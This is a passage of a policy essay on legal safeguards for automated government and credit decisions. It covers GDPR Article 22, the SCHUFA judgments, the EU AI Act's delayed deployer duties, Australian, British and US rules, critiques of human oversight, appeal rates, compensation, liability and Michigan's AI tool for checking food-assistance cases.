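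The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

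A deployer could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but courts have made this harder. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's decisions to cut off drivers it suspected of fraud were solely automated, because its staff's role in them was little more than symbolic.

Another way around the rule is to split the work between two companies. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the decisions. On that view, she could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

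The Court of Justice of the EU held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) that a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when lenders draw strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can violate it even if nobody complains.

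This is a sensible way to establish who holds decision authority, because it depends on what happens to people with low scores, not on the job titles of those involved. But it leaves a wide range of refusal rates unsettled. The score clearly decides the outcome if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, but if the bank refuses 60, a court could rule either way. The right is also slow to use. The judgment came more than five years after the woman complained to the regulator in October 2018, and by then SCHUFA had erased the score, according to its own submission.

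In February 2025, the same court considered the case of a customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It ruled that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and that a complex formula is not enough.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace the right with a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. Companies could also use automated decisions for contracts even when a person could have made the decision. Europe's data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop the changes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)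 announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

### The AI Act's duties and their delay

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that help decide on benefits, credit, jobs or policing. Builders must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, overrule them and stop them. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the duties of deployers, who must:

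- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep its automatic logs for a suitable period, and for at least six months
- tell people when it makes, or helps to make, decisions about them

The duty to suspend is probably the most valuable for irreversible decisions, because it requires a deployer to act on a reason for concern without waiting for proof. DEWR, by contrast, waited months after receiving draft legal advice. The six-month minimum for keeping logs, however, is short. Australia's miscounted reconnection deadlines went unnoticed for almost four years, so a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have lost most of the evidence of whom the fault affected.

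Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if things go wrong. This makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody had thought about the risk. But a deployer can apparently complete the assessment without measuring the system's error rate, the figure it most needs.

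Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
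| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Other older systems | Only if the design changes significantly |

The exemption in the last row gives deployers a reason to hurry. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 may avoid the high-risk duties for as long as the design stays much the same, while a rival that tests a new system for two more months must comply from the first day. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model sold after the deadline. Some exemption is reasonable, because rebuilding every old system at once would be expensive, but this one favours the systems that have had the least scrutiny.

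The same regulation loosened a training duty on deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. The regulation also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments in their fundamental rights assessments, which mostly reduces paperwork.

Two gaps in the EU AI Act matter more for the cases that inquiries have examined. First, the Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt, which divided annual pay by 26, although Article 22 of the GDPR could have applied. Second, the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

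### Australia, Britain and the United States

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions and a body to monitor them. The Australian government agreed, at least in principle, and consulted on a framework in November 2024, but it had not passed one by the end of 2025. Since December 2025, agencies have worked under a stricter AI policy that requires them to assess the impact of certain uses and name someone accountable for each. Such a policy is easier to change than a statute, and claimants can't normally sue if an agency breaches it.

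From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their software makes, or substantially helps to make, with personal information. This may be useful to journalists and advocacy groups, but a person whose payment has just stopped is unlikely to start by reading the agency's privacy policy.

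Britain has loosened its main rule on automated decisions, Article 22, which it inherited from the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with effect from February 2026, and organisations can now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the old exceptions. The stricter approach still applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful* human involvement, which should stop a deployer from relying on an employee who only clicks a button. Overall, the Act moves protection from before the decision to after it, which works much better for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as refusing a phone contract, than for those that cost someone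 their home.

A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 sets rules for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human review and appeals where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply. These requirements are stricter than Australia's, at least on paper, and most of them carried over from the previous administration's version. But the new memorandum dropped earlier duties to notify people of adverse decisions involving AI and to let them opt out where practicable. An agency can also exempt its own systems, because its chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

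### Green's case against relying on oversight

All of these laws are based on the assumption that human oversight improves a system's decisions. Ben Green of the University of Michigan challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 policies from around the world and compared the role they gave people with research on how people use algorithms. Some policies restricted solely automated decisions, some required that staff be free to overrule the software, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

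Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, for the reasons that experiments on automation bias suggest. He also argued that oversight requirements can do harm. A government that would never let a flawed program decide by itself may adopt it once an official has to approve each result. If the official can't catch the errors, the requirement makes a bad system look acceptable, and when the system fails, the official takes the blame instead of the people who bought it.

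His alternative, *institutional oversight*, has two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and show with evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public, or its representatives, must then review and approve the justification before the agency can go ahead. Amsterdam's welfare pilot came fairly close to the first stage, since the city tested its model against a stated aim and dropped it when the results were poor.

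The argument is strongest where a reviewer sees only what the software saw. For example, the AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately, but if both compare the same blurred photograph, the second check adds little. Green's method is limited, though, because he compared policies with studies done elsewhere and did not measure whether agencies with oversight rules make fewer mistakes than agencies without them.

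There is some evidence that review can prevent errors when the reviewer learns something new. In Australia's compliance system, private employment providers report job seekers who miss compulsory tasks, and officials at Services Australia then talk to the person. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the officials rejected 27% of 18,170 reports of serious failures, or about 4,900, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Common reasons were illness and confusion about the time or place. These officials were reviewing other people's reports and not an algorithm's, but the lesson about new information should carry over. (It did not help with the law itself, because the software then cancelled benefits without the further judgment the law required.)

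Defenders of human review also value having someone who must answer for a decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several jobs that a person might do, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the process down or absorbing liability, and argue that lawmakers should specify which they want. An official who can't detect errors may still be able to hear a claimant out and explain a refusal. But a law that holds her answerable for errors she couldn't have found is unfair to her and protects the deployer more than the claimant.

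Green's second stage can fail if the approvers lack important information. A Cabinet committee approved Robodebt after receiving a proposal that did not disclose the use of income averaging. A requirement to publish one worked example of the calculation might have been a better safeguard than the committee's vote, because anyone who had worked irregular hours could have spotted the problem.

### What a low appeal rate shows

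Decisions can be wrong even when few people appeal them, though deployers sometimes treat a lack of appeals as a sign that they are right. The clearest evidence is MiDAS. Few people appealed its fraud findings, yet Michigan's agency later reversed 70% of those that nobody had contested.

Even within a single programme, reversal rates can differ widely depending on which decisions are counted. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the two sides gave the US Supreme Court reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6%. The low figure was a share of all decisions, including those nobody had challenged, and the high one was a share of decisions appealed at a late stage, so neither measured how many decisions were wrong.

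Audits by the inspector general of the US health department show how a random sample can give a better estimate of wrong refusals than appeals do. In 2018 the office reported that patients and doctors had appealed about 1% of refusals by private insurers in the Medicare programme, and that the insurers had reversed 75% of the refusals that were appealed. In 2022 it reported that, in a random sample of refusals to approve treatment in advance, 13% of the requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If both sets of figures applied to the same 10,000 refusals, about 1,300 would be wrong, but only about 100 would be appealed and 75 reversed. The comparison is rough, because the audits covered different years and kinds of refusal, and a successful appeal may rest on new documents. It still suggests that the insurers were wrong far less often than the 75% reversal rate implied, and that appeals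 corrected only a small share of the wrong refusals.

People have good reason not to appeal when they don't know why a decision was made, because they can hardly judge whether it is worth contesting. In a template letter, Services Australia told people only that they had lost their benefit because they had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement. The letter did not explain why the official had rejected their excuse, and it mentioned the right to a review in small print at the end. The Ombudsman also watched recordings of four investigations of job seekers, and in one the official never offered a review.

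Some of the most important decisions cannot be appealed. Before officials could cancel a benefit, a provider had usually recorded five demerits against the person, and Services Australia had assessed whether the person was capable of meeting their requirements. The person could not appeal either decision. Services Australia carried out 3,820 of these assessments between July and September 2024 and found that 51% of the people were not capable of doing what their provider had asked. In about 60% of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed. Someone too ashamed to tell a stranger they were homeless might have been wrongly assessed as capable.

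DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged over a two-year period. An agency that doesn't record challenges can't learn from them or cite a lack of challenges as evidence that decisions are sound.

### When the decision takes effect first

An appeal against a benefit cut protects people much better if payments continue in the meantime. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because someone with no other income may be unable to live while she waits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It reasoned that disability benefits aren't based on financial need, that medical evidence is relatively easy to assess on paper, and that hearings for everyone would be costly. It acknowledged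 that a final decision could take more than a year.

George Eldridge's case shows the risk in that reasoning. According to Justice Brennan's dissent, after the payments stopped, the family's home was foreclosed on and their furniture was repossessed, and Eldridge, his wife and their children slept in one bed. A court could later have awarded him the missed payments, but it probably could not have returned the house.

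Australia's compliance system allowed job seekers with few recorded failures five business days to give a reason before a suspension took effect. For those in the "penalty zone", who were closest to losing their benefit altogether, the order was reversed and payments were suspended immediately. The 4,900 reports that Services Australia rejected all concerned people in this zone, so their payments had presumably stopped before anyone heard their explanation.

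The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days. For each person this spared a suspension, the agency would delay suspending almost three others whose failures it later confirmed. The delay is a small drawback if the alternative is a missed rent payment, though a longer one would need a stronger case. Notice also has to be accurate. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning job seekers that another failure could end their benefit, seven months after DEWR paused those cancellations.

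### What late compensation can restore

Compensation can make up for a financial loss if the agency can find the person and the person can prove the loss, but both become harder with time. Of the 313 people whom DEWR did not at first recommend for compensation over its unlawful cancellations, only 54 had sent further information by December 2025. The other 259 may have had nothing to add, but as with low appeal rates, an agency can't infer from silence that someone suffered no loss.

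DEWR's first letters did not give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it, so people had to search their records without knowing which month to check. The later letters announcing compensation left out the amount, which Services Australia sent separately. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have invited people to describe all their losses, including stress and trauma, before it decided what to pay.

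If an agency assesses each loss exactly, it will pay late and miss people without records, but paying everyone a fixed sum will overpay some and underpay others. When the agency caused the error and the sums are small, it seems better to pay a fixed sum quickly and let people claim more. DEWR's procedure let people claim more but was slow, since DEWR first contacted people three years after the earliest cancellations.

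### Liability and personal sign-off

When a reviewer can't fairly be blamed for a flawed system, a law can hold whoever approved the launch responsible. Since 2016, British banking rules have made named senior managers responsible for particular parts of a bank. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform before it was ready, and many could not use their accounts. Service did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready.

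It is less clear whether the threat of such fines changes behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved conduct. But the firms were assessing themselves in a survey by their own regulator, and nobody had compared them with similar firms outside the regime.

American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies then manipulated their accounting less but more often changed how they ran the business to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research. The Act also brought in other reforms, so the study can't isolate the effect of certification. Certification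 also doesn't prevent honest mistakes, as when Knight Capital's chief executive certified controls that he wrongly believed to be adequate.

Psychological research suggests how to make a sign-off useful. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people think more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to justify their decision-making process to an audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. A senior officer should therefore sign before launch, and an outside body should be able to question her. She should also sign specific statements that she can check, such as the error rate found in testing, the number of wrong decisions expected in the first month and the name of the person who can stop the system, rather than a general statement that the agency "has processes".

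Financial liability can change behaviour without improving results. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty could not sue for malpractice. Immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5% and did no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits had apparently led doctors to order care of little value. A benefits agency facing liability might similarly require more signatures on each file without improving the evidence in it.

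The EU is extending liability for manufacturers more than for deployers. A revised directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it would not help someone who wrongly lost a benefit and suffered only financial loss. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

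### Michigan's food-assistance tool

Michigan's Department of Health and Human Services is now using AI to check food-assistance cases, about a decade after the state stopped MiDAS from making automatic fraud findings. A different agency used MiDAS, so the new system is a test of whether the state as a whole learned from that failure.

Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, described the tool to state senators in March. Staff can review only a few cases by hand. The tool, which runs on a Google platform, reads every case line by line before the money goes out and directs staff to the cases most likely to contain a payment error. Other software copies information from documents such as payslips, and staff can check the copied information.

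Some things have improved. The department says that its eligibility staff remain responsible for all decisions and that the tool, unlike MiDAS, only flags discrepancies. Checking a case before payment also avoids demanding money back years later, after a family has spent it. Under federal rules, a household already receiving food assistance can usually keep it during an appeal if it asks in time, although it may have to repay the money if it loses.

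A 2025 federal law creates a worrying financial incentive by requiring states to pay part of the cost of food assistance if they make too many payment errors. From October 2027, a state with an error rate below 6% will generally pay nothing, and one at 10% or more will pay 15% of the cost. For a state that distributes $3 billion a year, that is $450 million. Overpaying or underpaying a family counts as an error, but wrongly rejecting one does not. A state can therefore lower its error rate by refusing doubtful cases, including those of people who qualify.

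Knezek also told the senators that the tool could target the cases "most likely for fraud". The federal error rate doesn't measure fraud, and many payment errors are honest mistakes by applicants or staff. MiDAS did its worst damage by treating discrepancies as evidence of intent to defraud. If staff learn to see the new tool's flags the same way, their involvement may not protect applicants much.

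Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, asked how well the department had tested the tool. In its reply to Michigan Advance, the department described data security and staff responsibility but gave no error rate. It tells applicants that it may verify their information through data matching and review, but not that AI has read their file. The federal memorandum on high-impact AI would require testing before use, but it binds federal agencies, not Michigan.

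The department could settle much of this by having staff redo a random sample of cases from the original documents, without seeing the tool's flags. The sample would have to include refusals, because the federal error rate gives the state no reason to check them for mistakes.
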